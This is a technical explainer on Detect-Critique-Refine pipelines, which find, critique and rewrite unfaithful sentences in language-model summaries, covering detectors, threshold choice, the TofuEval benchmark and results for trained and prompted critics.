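# Detect-Critique-Refine pipelines for correcting language-model outputs

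## What the three steps do

When a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, summarises a document, the summary often contains something the document does not support, such as a wrong date or a remark credited to the wrong speaker. Detect-Critique-Refine is a method for correcting these errors after the model has written the text. The first step finds the unsupported sentences, the second identifies the wrong words and explains why they are wrong, and the third rewrites the text. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and the three steps. *MAMM-REFINE* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the steps and used several models for each.

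The response is the text the model wrote, and the source document is the text it should be based on. A sentence is faithful if the source document states or implies it, and unfaithful otherwise. Faithfulness differs from truth. If the minutes of a meeting misprint a date, a summary that repeats the misprint is faithful, and one that silently corrects it is not.

A simpler alternative to repairing a response is to discard it and generate another. Wadhwa and colleagues favour repair when generation is expensive, or when the response already meets other constraints, such as a length limit, that a new attempt could break. Repair also helps when a person needs most of the text to stay as it is, for instance because a colleague has already approved it. The case for repair is less settled outside these situations. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues,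 2024) surveyed research on correction and found that studies often didn't compare it with strong alternatives, such as sampling several responses and choosing among them.

Wadhwa and colleagues set two conditions for success. Write D for the source document, r for the response, r_new for the rewritten response and E for a function that scores faithfulness. The first condition is

E(D, r_new) > E(D, r).

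The first condition requires the rewrite to improve the faithfulness score, but not to be perfect, because people disagree about what a passage implies and no firm line separates faithful text from unfaithful text. The second condition is that the rewrite keeps the style, structure and most of the content of the original. Without it, a rewrite could meet the first condition by deleting every doubtful sentence. Wadhwa and colleagues check the second condition by counting the words that the rewrite inserts, deletes and substitutes, and by reading samples, but they give priority to the faithfulness score.

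### The algorithm

The procedure needs a detector to label sentences, a critic to write feedback, and a refiner to rewrite the response. These can be three different models, or one model can fill more than one role.

1. Split the response r into sentences.
2. Open an empty list, F, for the feedback.
3. For each sentence, give the detector the sentence, the whole response and the source document. The detector returns 1 if it finds an error and 0 if it does not.
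4. For each sentence with a 1, give the critic the same three inputs. The critic returns a critique, which quotes the error span (the exact words that make the sentence unfaithful), explains what is wrong with it and suggests a fix. Add the critique to F.
5. After the last sentence, give the refiner F, the response and the source document. The refiner returns the new response. If every sentence got a 0, leave the response alone.

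An invented example shows the data at each stage. The source document is the minutes of a council meeting: "Ms Ortega reported that repairs to the roof of the Elm Street library will cost $40,000. Members voted five to two to fund them. The library will close on 12 May and reopen on 2 June." A model has summarised the minutes in three sentences, one of which gives a wrong date.

| Step | Input | Output |
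|---|---|---|
| Split | The response | (1) "The council voted to fund roof repairs at the Elm Street library." (2) "The library will close on 2 June." (3) "Ms Ortega put the cost at $40,000." |
| Detect | Each sentence in turn, with the response and the minutes | (1) 0, (2) 1, (3) 0 |
| Critique | Sentence 2, with the response and the minutes | "The minutes give 2 June as the day the library reopens, not the day it closes. The error span is 'on 2 June'. To fix this, change the span to 'on 12 May'." |
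| Refine | The critique, the response and the minutes | "The council voted to fund roof repairs at the Elm Street library. The library will close on 12 May. Ms Ortega put the cost at $40,000." |

The wrong date appears in the minutes as the date of another event, so a program that only checked whether each date was in the source would have missed the error. Sentences 1 and 3 never reach the critic, so it only has to determine what is wrong with a sentence, not whether it is wrong. But the later steps depend on the detector. If it had passed sentence 2, F would have stayed empty and the reader would have received the wrong closing date.

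Wadhwa and colleagues pool the critiques and rewrite once, rather than rewriting each flagged sentence inside the loop, so that the refiner can place each edit in context and produce a coherent text. Suppose the invented summary had a fourth sentence, "Borrowers have until 2 June to return their books", and the detector flagged that one as well. A refiner given one sentence and one critique at a time would probably write "12 May" twice in a row, but a refiner given both critiques and the full text can write "until then" the second time.

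Some pipelines leave out one or two of the steps. In direct refinement, a model gets a single prompt to fix any inconsistencies in the response, with no detection or critique first. Detect-then-refine uses the same kind of general instruction but applies it only to responses the detector has flagged. Critique-then-refine has no separate detector, so the critic reviews every sentence and must write "no error" where it finds none. These distinctions are not perfectly sharp, because in Wan and colleagues' version the detector writes a short reason along with its label, and that reason can stand in for a critique.

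### Where the idea came from

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to do nearly all of this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). The model learned to summarize a text on a given topic, judge whether a summary had flaws, write a critique, judge whether a critique was helpful, and rewrite the summary with or without a critique. In one example, a story is about a king in the video game Minecraft, but the summary sets it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention the game, and the rewrite adds it.

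Their main purpose was to help human evaluators notice flaws, and rewriting tested whether the critiques were any good. Rewriting helped large models but did little for small ones, and critiques seemed to beat direct refinement only when the model wrote several and kept the best. Choosing among eight fresh answers worked about as well for roughly the same computation. Saunders and colleagues also noted that the model's own estimate of whether an answer had flaws could be used to decide whether to ask for a critique, which is an early form of the detection step.

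*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) dropped the training. It prompts one model to write an output, give feedback on it, and rewrite it, repeating the last two steps for up to four rounds. The feedback is meant to be "actionable", meaning that it contains a concrete change to make, and "specific", meaning that it identifies the phrases to change. In later critiques, the suggested fix provides the concrete change and the error span identifies the phrases.

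Self-Refine improved results on most of the seven tasks tested, but in mathematics it added at most 0.2 percentage points with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT or GPT-4. The model could not detect whether there was an error, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When the model received outside information on whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5%. This is a strong early argument for a separate detector. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues supports this, finding that feedback is the bottleneck and that correction works well where reliable external feedback exists. Wadhwa and colleagues built such a check into the procedure by using a specialised model to decide whether a sentence is wrong.

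### The test material

Much of the evidence on these pipelines comes from summaries, and the human judgements come from one dataset, *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024). It draws on 100 English dialogues of 800 to 1,200 words, half from MediaSum (NPR and CNN interview transcripts) and half from MeetingBank (city council meetings). A language model proposed three topics for each dialogue. Five models of the time (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna-7B and three sizes of WizardLM) then summarised the dialogue on each topic, with instructions to use fewer than 50 words. This produced 1,479 usable summaries containing 3,966 sentences.

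Professional linguistic annotators gave each sentence a yes-or-no label for faithfulness and wrote a short explanation for every sentence they rejected. Tang and colleagues sorted the errors into seven types:

- information that is not in the source
- a fact attached to the wrong person or thing
- an opinion stated as fact
- faulty reasoning
- the wrong tense or degree of certainty
- outright contradiction
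- a subtle shift of meaning

The closing date in the library example belongs to the second type. In a real example of the last type, a summary says that a trial will "begin" on Monday when the source says it will resume.

A summary counts as faithful only if every sentence in it is faithful, so summaries are unfaithful much more often than sentences are. On the main topics of the MediaSum dialogues, 8.8% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's sentences were unfaithful, but 22.2% of its summaries contained at least one such sentence.

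The labels are useful but open to dispute. Where two annotators judged the same material, their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.42 for MediaSum and 0.34 for MeetingBank. Tang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to annotators who had rejected sentences for the wrong reason, for example because the summary was incomplete, and they removed those labels in a second review. The explanations were more consistent, and when both annotators rejected a sentence, they gave equivalent reasons more than 95% of the time. The annotators did not mark errors that arise only from how two sentences fit together.

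For longer responses, Wadhwa and colleagues took requests to summarise an enclosed text from UltraChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. They used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to write the responses. The 272 test responses average 227 words, and 24% were correct to begin with. The 267 TofuEval summaries average 52 words, and 57% were correct to begin with. Only TofuEval has human labels and explanations, so any test that compares a critique with a human explanation has to use that set.

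The two main papers also use TofuEval differently. Wadhwa and colleagues test only on the MediaSum half. Wan and colleagues use both halves and pick one of the five summaries at random for each topic, which leaves 120 test summaries per half. They also test on UltraChat as unfamiliar material and tune nothing on it. The "MediaSum" results in the two papers therefore come from different sets of summaries.

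### The measures

Four automatic measures recur in the results. AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published in 2023, runs from 0 to 1 and uses a fairly small language model trained to judge whether one text supports another. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it, AlignScore cuts the source document into chunks of about 350 tokens (word fragments) and the response into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's best score and averages these. With a(cⱼ, sᵢ) for the support that chunk j gives to sentence i, and n sentences in the response,

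AlignScore(D, r) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ a(cⱼ, sᵢ).

Wadhwa and colleagues report the change in AlignScore between the original response and the rewrite. AlignScore averages over the sentences in a response, so one wrong date in a long response barely changes the score. Each sentence gets its maximum score against any single chunk of the source, so a faithful sentence that combines facts from two distant parts of the source may still score badly.

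The second measure is a rating from 1 to 5 by a version of GPT-4. The prompt lists the seven error types and describes each grade, from 5 for a completely consistent response down to 1 for an entirely inconsistent one. The model lists the errors it finds, then gives the grade. Wadhwa and colleagues rate the original and the rewrite in separate calls and report the difference. Such ratings agree only loosely with human ratings. When Wan and colleagues rated 25 summaries by hand, the rank correlation with the model's ratings was 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order.

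For the win rate, GPT-4 rates the original response and the rewrite from 1 to 5 in one call, with the two in random order. The rewrite wins if its rating is higher, and the paper reports the shares of wins, ties and losses. A response that the pipeline leaves unchanged should tie, so a method that edits few responses cannot have a high win rate, however good its edits are.

The MiniCheck score relies on a small fact-checking model which, according to *MiniCheck* (2024), matches GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. Wadhwa and colleagues also use this model as their detector, which biases the score because an error the model misses during detection can go uncorrected and then be scored as correct. For fairness, they apply the score only to the two pipelines that include the detector.

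The two papers also compute this score in different units. Wadhwa and colleagues report the percentage of whole summaries that MiniCheck accepts, while Wan and colleagues score each sentence and average over sentences. If 40 of 100 three-sentence summaries each contain one unfaithful sentence, and a pipeline repairs 20 of those sentences, the score rises from 60% to 80% when counted by summary and from 86.7% to 93.3% when counted by sentence. A 20-point gain in the 2024 paper can therefore represent the same amount of repair as a gain of under 7 points in the 2025 paper.

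## Detection: deciding which sentences need correction

In the algorithm of Wadhwa and colleagues, the detector receives the source document, the whole response, and the sentence to be checked. However, MiniCheck, the small checker they use, takes only the document and one sentence at a time. It computes a score between 0 and 1 for how well the document supports the sentence, then compares the score with a fixed threshold. Wan and colleagues instead prompt a large model, which writes out its reasoning before answering yes or no.

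Detection is hard because one sentence can make several claims. In an example from *MiniCheck*, an interviewer remarks that airlines will blame the weather and labour problems for their troubles. A guest replies that the weather is a fair excuse but labour is not. A summary of the exchange states that airlines blame both and that experts disagree. This is mostly right, but the guest disagreed only about labour. To catch the error, a detector has to separate the claims and combine remarks from two speakers.

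### A small trained checker

MiniCheck is small by current standards, with 770 million parameters. Human-labeled examples of real errors are scarce, so its developers used GPT-4 to generate 14,000 training examples by two methods.

One method starts from a claim and invents documents for it. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into simple facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, then writes a document containing all of these sentences. For example, one claim is that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000. The invented document gives the stadium's original capacity as 1,500 and mentions a renovation that doubled it, without stating the total. To make an unfaithful example, GPT-4 rewrites the document without one sentence of a pair, such as the one about the renovation. The claim stays the same and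 the document barely changes, so a model can't get the label right by matching words. GPT-4 also checked these altered documents, and the developers discarded the 53% that still supported the claim.

The other method starts from real news articles. GPT-4 summarises each third of an article in one sentence. A program then deletes sentences from that third, one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text supports. GPT-4 also checks the summary against the other two thirds, which often support only part of it.

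The developers also added 21,000 difficult examples from ANLI, an older dataset for judging whether one text implies another, but MiniCheck's accuracy depended mostly on the synthetic examples. Its average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools human-labelled sentences from ten datasets, including TofuEval, was 74.7% with the synthetic examples and 59.9% without them. This is a little surprising because the synthetic examples are noisy. Three annotators reviewed 80 of them and, after settling their differences, found that the automatic labels were right about 80% of the time. The annotators' own first answers were right 85% to 88% of the time.

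For long documents, MiniCheck splits the source into chunks of about 500 words, scores the sentence against each chunk and keeps the highest score. A TofuEval dialogue splits into two or three chunks. As with AlignScore, this can mark a faithful sentence such as "The library will be closed for three weeks" as unsupported if the closing and reopening dates fall in different chunks.

Splitting each sentence into simple facts before checking it lowered MiniCheck's average by 1.4 points and raised GPT-4's by only 0.3. It also increased the cost two to four times.

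### Prompted models, decision models and span labels

Any capable language model can serve as a detector if prompted to judge which sentences need correction. When GPT-4 labelled all the sentences of a TofuEval summary in one call instead of one at a time, its accuracy hardly changed and the cost of the test fell from $16.70 to $6.72. A prompted model can also explain its judgment, which MiniCheck cannot do.

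More reasoning may not improve accuracy much. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 sentences from LLM-AggreFact. Raising its reasoning setting from low to high increased balanced accuracy from 73.8% to 74.1% and the cost by a fifth. This is a weak test, though, because the prompt forbade written reasoning and the model typically used about 21 tokens of hidden reasoning even at the high setting.

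In 2026 several companies released decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return only a probability for each. They are very cheap to run. A thousand checks cost about 5 cents with Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra, according to do Rosario and Atef. Like MiniCheck, a decision model gives no reason for its verdict, so the critic has to identify the error itself.

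Span-level detectors mark the exact words that lack support, instead of only judging the whole sentence. A sentence is unfaithful if it contains any marked words. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label about 112,000 summaries this way, then used them to train better summarisers. In one source dialogue, Robert offers to collect some balloons and asks for the shop's address, but in the summary he provides it. Such errors can be a small part of the text. GPT-4o marked only 8% of the tokens in the unfaithful news summaries that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for one dataset.

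Finding exactly where an error is is harder than noticing that there is one. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested language models on chains of reasoning, some of which contained a planted error. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of the errors but found the exact step in only 55.8% of cases. It also flagged 29.6% of the chains that had no planted error, so its high detection rate came partly from flagging chains too readily.

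### Choosing a threshold

The threshold determines which kind of mistake a detector makes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 sentences are unfaithful, and that the detector passes every sentence whose support score is above the threshold. These invented counts show what happens as the threshold rises:

| Threshold | Errors caught | Misses | False alarms | Faithful sentences passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
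| 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 760 | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 130 | 70 | 120 | 680 | 75.0% |
| 0.7 | 160 | 40 | 280 | 520 | 72.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of unfaithful sentences the detector catches and the share of faithful ones it passes. For the middle row,

½ × (130/200 + 680/800) = ½ × (65% + 85%) = 75%.

The top and bottom rows have the same balanced accuracy, but one leaves 100 errors in the text and the other leaves 40. The one that leaves 40 also raises 280 false alarms, nearly two-thirds of the sentences it flags.

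Real detectors differ just as much. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared several on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which annotators marked the unsupported words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's small decision model both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the unfaithful responses and flagged 3.2% of the faithful ones. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and flagged 28.8%. On these responses, a pipeline built on GPT-6 Sol would send about 500 faithful ones for repair, and one built on Perplexity's model would let about 300 unfaithful ones through.

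Balanced accuracy can reverse a ranking based on plain accuracy. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that combines three models and counts evidence against a sentence only when two of them agree. On the MediaSum half of TofuEval, with 554 faithful and 172 unfaithful sentences, it caught 100 errors and raised 48 false alarms. One of its three models, used alone, caught 81 errors and raised 13 false alarms. The single model classified more sentences correctly, 622 against 606, but the combination has the higher balanced accuracy, 74.7% against 72.4%, because unfaithful sentences are rarer and each one therefore counts about three times as much as a faithful one.

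False alarms become a bigger problem as the model writing the responses improves. If GauntletScore kept the same error rates on 1,000 sentences of which 8.8% were unfaithful, the share for GPT-3.5-Turbo on MediaSum, it would catch 51 errors and raise 79 false alarms.

Moving the threshold helps only if the scores are spread out and rank sentences in roughly the right order. Most trained checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, according to *MiniCheck*, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. Large models have a similar problem. GPT-6 Sol assigned at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes.

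*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied RAGAS, a widely used faithfulness metric, to 20 chatbot responses, five of which a human had judged clean. All 20 scored below the maximum, and no threshold separated the clean responses from the rest. RAGAS had counted advice, simple arithmetic and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims. The sample is tiny, but any detector that treats every sentence as a claim about the source could make this kind of mistake.

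A detector's accuracy also depends on the task. *MuninAI* (2026) tested MiniCheck on 120 RAGTruth responses using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful response scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. The AUROC was 0.95 for question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 for the other two tasks. Anyone setting a threshold therefore needs labelled examples of the kind of text the pipeline will correct.

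### The test on TofuEval

Wan and colleagues compared detectors on 324 MediaSum sentences and 328 MeetingBank sentences from TofuEval. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy in per cent. In the last three rows, two models read each other's answers and could change their own.

| Detector | MediaSum | MeetingBank |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| MiniCheck | 72.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 76.5 |
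| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.3 | 80.2 |

Pairing a model with a copy of itself barely changed the scores. GPT-4o gained 0.4 points on MediaSum, and the other three results fell slightly. Pairing GPT-4o with Claude beat the better of the two by 1.6 points on MediaSum and 2.5 on MeetingBank. This fits Wan and colleagues' argument for mixing models, that different models make different mistakes and might correct each other.

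These gains rest on very few sentences. About a quarter of the sentences in the full MediaSum test set are unfaithful. If the same is true of this sample, each unfaithful sentence changes the score by about 0.6 points, and judging three more of them correctly would account for the whole gain on MediaSum. MiniCheck's poor result on MeetingBank is also uncertain, since it scored 77.3% on the full set of 772 sentences in its developers' own test. The lead of large models on MeetingBank may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

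### Detection in 2026

The models in that table are old, but newer detectors are only moderately better. LLM-AggreFact now has an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, and its public leaderboard ranks detectors by average balanced accuracy across all eleven. In November 2026 the highest published average was 79.5%, for Nimble v4 Max, a decision model from Bespoke Labs. GauntletScore also reached 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, treat the two as tied because their figure has a margin of error of about one point either way.

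For a fair comparison with 2024, the averages below leave out RAGTruth. The Qwen3-32B figures come from *HalluGuard* (2025).

| Detector | Year | Average of the ten original datasets | TofuEval, MediaSum | TofuEval, MeetingBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 2024 | 74.7 | 73.6 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 76.7 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Jev | 2026 | 77.9 | 74.5 | 83.7 |
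| Clef (Cloudflare) | 2026 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| Nimble v4 Max | 2026 | 78.4 | 73.3 | 82.4 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 80.4 |

The average score has risen by less than four points since GPT-4. On the MediaSum half of TofuEval, the best 2026 system scores less than two points above MiniCheck. Models have improved greatly at most other tasks over this period, so the labels may now be limiting the scores, because a detector cannot agree with the annotators much more often than the annotators agree with each other. If so, the newest detectors may be better than their scores suggest.

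Small detectors are still competitive. A 7-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck once led the leaderboard, and LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes this to how its developers selected the training data. In the test by Do Rosario and Atef, Jev scored half a point below GPT-6 Astra, well within the margin of error, and cost about 1/187 as much. But Jev missed 46 of the 198 unfaithful sentences, while GPT-6 Astra missed 28. That difference may justify GPT-6 Astra's higher cost in a pipeline meant to find errors.

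Another option is to use a second model only for the doubtful cases. Liu and colleagues had one decision model judge most RAGTruth cases and passed its least confident verdicts to another. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, two points above GPT-6 Sol, at a few per cent of its cost. Do Rosario and Atef similarly had Jev pass its doubtful cases to GPT-6 Astra. This was about as accurate as using GPT-6 Astra for every case and cost a third as much, but passing on the same number of randomly chosen cases worked just as well. It is still unclear whether a model's confidence is a good guide to which cases need a second model.

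For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose 660 summaries, mostly ones on which popular detectors had disagreed, and had people label them. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, and MiniCheck had 50.5%, about the same as guessing. These scores are low partly because the test was built from cases that are difficult for detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 79.5% for GPT-4o, which had scored 56.3% in the original test. The later test used a slightly larger set of articles and prompts that included human-labelled examples, so the improvement doesn't show how well a detector would do on a new document without such examples.

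### Where detection fails

Some sentences are unclear without their context. If a summary of the council minutes says "It will reopen three weeks later", a detector that sees only this sentence has to infer what "it" refers to. A model can first rewrite each sentence so that it stands alone. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 changed a third of the TofuEval sentences in this way, but across the benchmark GPT-4's accuracy as a detector stayed the same and MiniCheck's fell by 0.6 points. Apparently the detectors could already infer most of the missing context. These scores don't cover errors that arise only from how two sentences fit together, which TofuEval leaves unmarked.

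Small shifts of meaning are hard to detect because a fair paraphrase also changes the words. A detector strict enough to flag a change from "resume" to "begin" will probably flag some harmless rewording as well. GauntletScore is fairly strict, and it passed only 71% of the faithful sentences from Wikipedia. Many of its false alarms were fair paraphrases or sentences that added a trivial detail not in the source. It still caught only 33 of the 57 unfaithful summaries in a set of news articles, where a typical error is one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary. One of its component models caught 21.

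Longer sources seem to make detection less accurate. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for sources under 200 words and 77.4% for sources of 800 words or more. But the longer sources come from a different mix of datasets, so length may not be the only cause.

People disagree about some sentences. Bao and colleagues gave their annotators two extra labels, "benign" for unsupported content that is true or sensible anyway, and "questionable" for cases where the answer depends on whom you ask. Their agreement was 0.75 for clear cases and 0.58 when the grey areas were included, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Before the annotators discussed their answers, agreement in some batches was close to zero, partly because experienced annotators had overlooked errors. A pipeline's designer therefore has to decide whether to correct benign additions. For example, a summary that adds a country's name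 to a well-known city is unfaithful by the strict definition, but many readers would welcome the addition.

No reliable detector exists for some kinds of error. Liu and colleagues also tested whether detectors could spot responses that contradict themselves or ignore an instruction. GPT-6 Sol scored 77.1% on contradictions and 78.9% on ignored instructions, while Jev scored only 69.0% and 61.8%. In one set of step-by-step reasoning, Jev missed 81% of the contradictions. Omissions are even harder to detect, because a detector that labels sentences has no sentence to flag when a fact is missing. In *C2-Faith*, models were poor at rating the completeness of a chain of reasoning even when 70% of the content had been deleted, with a best correlation of about 0.33.

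The three-step pipeline cannot deliberately repair errors that the detector misses. If another sentence triggers a rewrite, the refiner might correct a missed error by chance, but it is instructed to make only the edits that the critiques call for. On the MediaSum half of TofuEval, GauntletScore would leave 72 of the 172 unfaithful sentences without a critique. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but it would also send the critic more sentences without errors.

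## Critique: locating the error and explaining it

A critique consists of an error span, a reason and a suggested fix. In one example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a summary states that California's high school exit exam has caused controversy "since its implementation in 2005". The critic writes that the document does not give the year, quotes that phrase as the error span, and suggests changing it to "since its implementation".

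The reason lets the refiner, or a human reader, check the objection against the document. A critique can be only partly right. In the exam example, the human annotator had also objected that the document doesn't mention any controversy since the exam began, and the suggested fix leaves that claim in place.

### The seven types of error

Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 the seven error types from TofuEval when they collected critiques from it. For TofuEval, Tang and colleagues had extended an older list, made for short chat conversations, to longer dialogues by adding types such as faulty reasoning and opinion stated as fact. The first five examples below are real, and the last two are invented using the council minutes from the library example.

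| Error type | What the summary states | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Information not in the source | President Obama has called for procurement reforms | The document does not mention such a call |
| Wrong person or thing | The current fleet is over budget and overdue | The planned replacement is over budget and overdue |
| Opinion stated as fact | Airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves | One speaker holds this opinion |
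| Faulty reasoning | Three carmakers will cut 300,000 jobs in total | The cuts are 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000, which add up to 100,000 |
| Wrong tense or certainty | A judge has allowed students who failed an exam to graduate | The ruling could allow them to graduate |
| Contradiction (invented) | The council refused to fund the roof repairs | Members voted to fund them |
| Subtle shift of meaning (invented) | The council narrowly approved the repairs | The vote was five to two |

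These errors need different repairs. The refiner can work out the right total for the job cuts from the document, and it can attribute an opinion to its speaker by adding a few words. Information that is not in the source usually has no correct replacement, so the refiner should delete it. Tang and colleagues found significantly more errors of this last type in summaries of topics that the dialogue barely mentions, where models added information from their own knowledge.

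### Training small critics on GPT-4's critiques

Wadhwa and colleagues used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. They took 2,416 responses from Llama 2 7B and discarded those in which MiniCheck found no error, roughly half. They gave GPT-4 each remaining response with its document, the list of error types and a statement that the response was inconsistent with the document. GPT-4 returned a JSON list of errors, each with the error span, the error type, an explanation and a corrected span.

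A program then used a fixed template to turn each entry into sentences that a refiner can read. The explanation comes first, followed by "The error span is" and the span, then "To fix this, consider changing the span to" and the correction. Asking GPT-4 for separate fields ensures that it supplies every part. The template omits the error type, though some explanations still indicate it by calling a detail "extrinsic".

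Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B learned to write these sentences when given the document, the response and one unfaithful sentence. Their prompt was shorter and did not list the error types. The training used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, and needed three graphics cards.

The template treats every error as a span to replace, which suits a wrong date better than an invented detail. One summary of a news broadcast included the claim that the Mars rover Curiosity will "study the planet's geology and climate", which was not in the broadcast. The fine-tuned Llama 3 critic located these words correctly but suggested replacing them with "touch down on Mars on August 6th". The summary had already mentioned the landing, so deletion would have been better. When Wadhwa and colleagues sorted 50 of this critic's suggestions by hand, 62% were pure substitutions and only 12% were pure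 deletions. GPT-4, the teacher model, also suggested few deletions (10%), so the shortage of deletions may come from the teacher as well as the template.

### What a critique has to contain

To test whether the refiner needs more than the error's location, Wadhwa and colleagues trained another Llama 3 8B critic to output only the error span. They gave the same refiner, a Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning, either this critic's output or the full critiques. The table shows the change in GPT-4's 1-to-5 rating and the share of responses for which the rewrite beat the original.

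| What the critic writes | TofuEval, rating | TofuEval, wins | UltraChat, rating | UltraChat, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span only | +0.19 | 13% | +0.04 | 8% |
| Span, reason and fix | +0.39 | 16% | +0.19 | 18% |

The original TofuEval summaries already averaged about 4.45 out of 5, so a critic could add at most about 0.55. Giving only the error's location produced about a third of that gain, and giving the full critique produced about 70%. The differences in the table are statistically significant except for the UltraChat ratings. The gap on TofuEval is smaller when measured by AlignScore, which rose by 0.08 with the location alone and by 0.10 with the full critique.

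This test adds the reason and the suggested fix together, so it cannot show which of them helps. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) separate them in *CriticGen*, though on reasoning problems instead of summaries. They trained one model to write a score, a reason, a suggestion and a rewritten answer, in that order. With all four parts, the version built on Qwen3.5-4B improved 73.5% of answers. Without the reason, the share fell to 60.5%, and without the suggestion, to 61.6%. A version trained to write only the new answer improved 62.4%, so either part alone was no better than neither. This fits the idea that a model needs both a reason and a suggestion, but here the same model writes the critique and the new answer, and a separate refiner might get more from either part alone.

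The value of detail is clearer in mathematics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, took a Qwen2.5-7B model that had stopped improving in training and collected the problems it had failed in all four attempts. When they told the model only that its solution was incorrect, it solved 7.1% of these problems. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.9%). A step-by-step critique raised the share to 55.4%, even though only 60% of the critiques were valid.

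Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage with an idealised model in which a solution has L steps and each step has S options. If the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, the solver may need up to Sᴸ attempts. A critique that locates the first wrong step cuts this to about S × L, because the solver can settle one step at a time. If the critique also gives the correct step, the solver needs only about L attempts. With ten steps and four options at each, the three totals are 1,048,576, 40 and 10.

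The model assumes that every critique is correct. It also fits a chain of reasoning better than a summary, where a refiner can usually correct one date without reworking the sentences after it. The smaller effect of detail on TofuEval is therefore unsurprising.

### Why general-purpose critics did worse

Wadhwa and colleagues tested three critique models from 2023, Shepherd, UltraCM and SelFee, in place of their own critic, each with several refiners. Shepherd's developers had not released it, so Wadhwa and colleagues used a version that others had trained on the same data. The table shows the change in GPT-4's rating, with a dash for each unreported combination.

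| Critic | TofuEval, Llama 3 8B refiner | TofuEval, GPT-4 refiner | UltraChat, Llama 3 8B refiner | UltraChat, GPT-4 refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd (13B) | +0.09 | +0.32 | 0.00 | +0.26 |
| UltraCM (13B) | +0.09 | +0.21 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| SelFee (7B) | −0.03 | +0.17 | +0.04 | +0.44 |
| SelFee (13B) | −0.15 | +0.24 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | +0.27 | – | +0.08 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | +0.39 | – | +0.19 | – |
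| GPT-4, prompted | – | +0.53 | – | +0.21 |

The general-purpose critics comment on the quality of a whole summary, even when the prompt asks about factual errors. For the Mars rover summary, Shepherd's critique was that the exact landing date was missing and the answer should be longer than 50 words, although the instructions set a 50-word limit. UltraCM praised the summary's accuracy and suggested making it more exciting. The smaller SelFee model suggested adding other stories from the same broadcast, such as Bill Clinton's visit to Nelson Mandela, and the larger SelFee model returned nothing. None of them mentioned the invented purpose of the mission.

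Feedback of this kind doesn't identify an error for the refiner to remove, and a request for more detail can lead the refiner to introduce a new error. This may be why feedback from the larger SelFee did harm. With the Llama 3 refiner, it made 31% of the TofuEval summaries worse and 12% better.

The fine-tuned critic had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on the same kinds of documents and requests. But Llama 3 8B, which had no such training, also beat all four general-purpose critics on TofuEval when prompted to find unsupported spans. Asking for the right kind of feedback apparently mattered more than special training as a critic.

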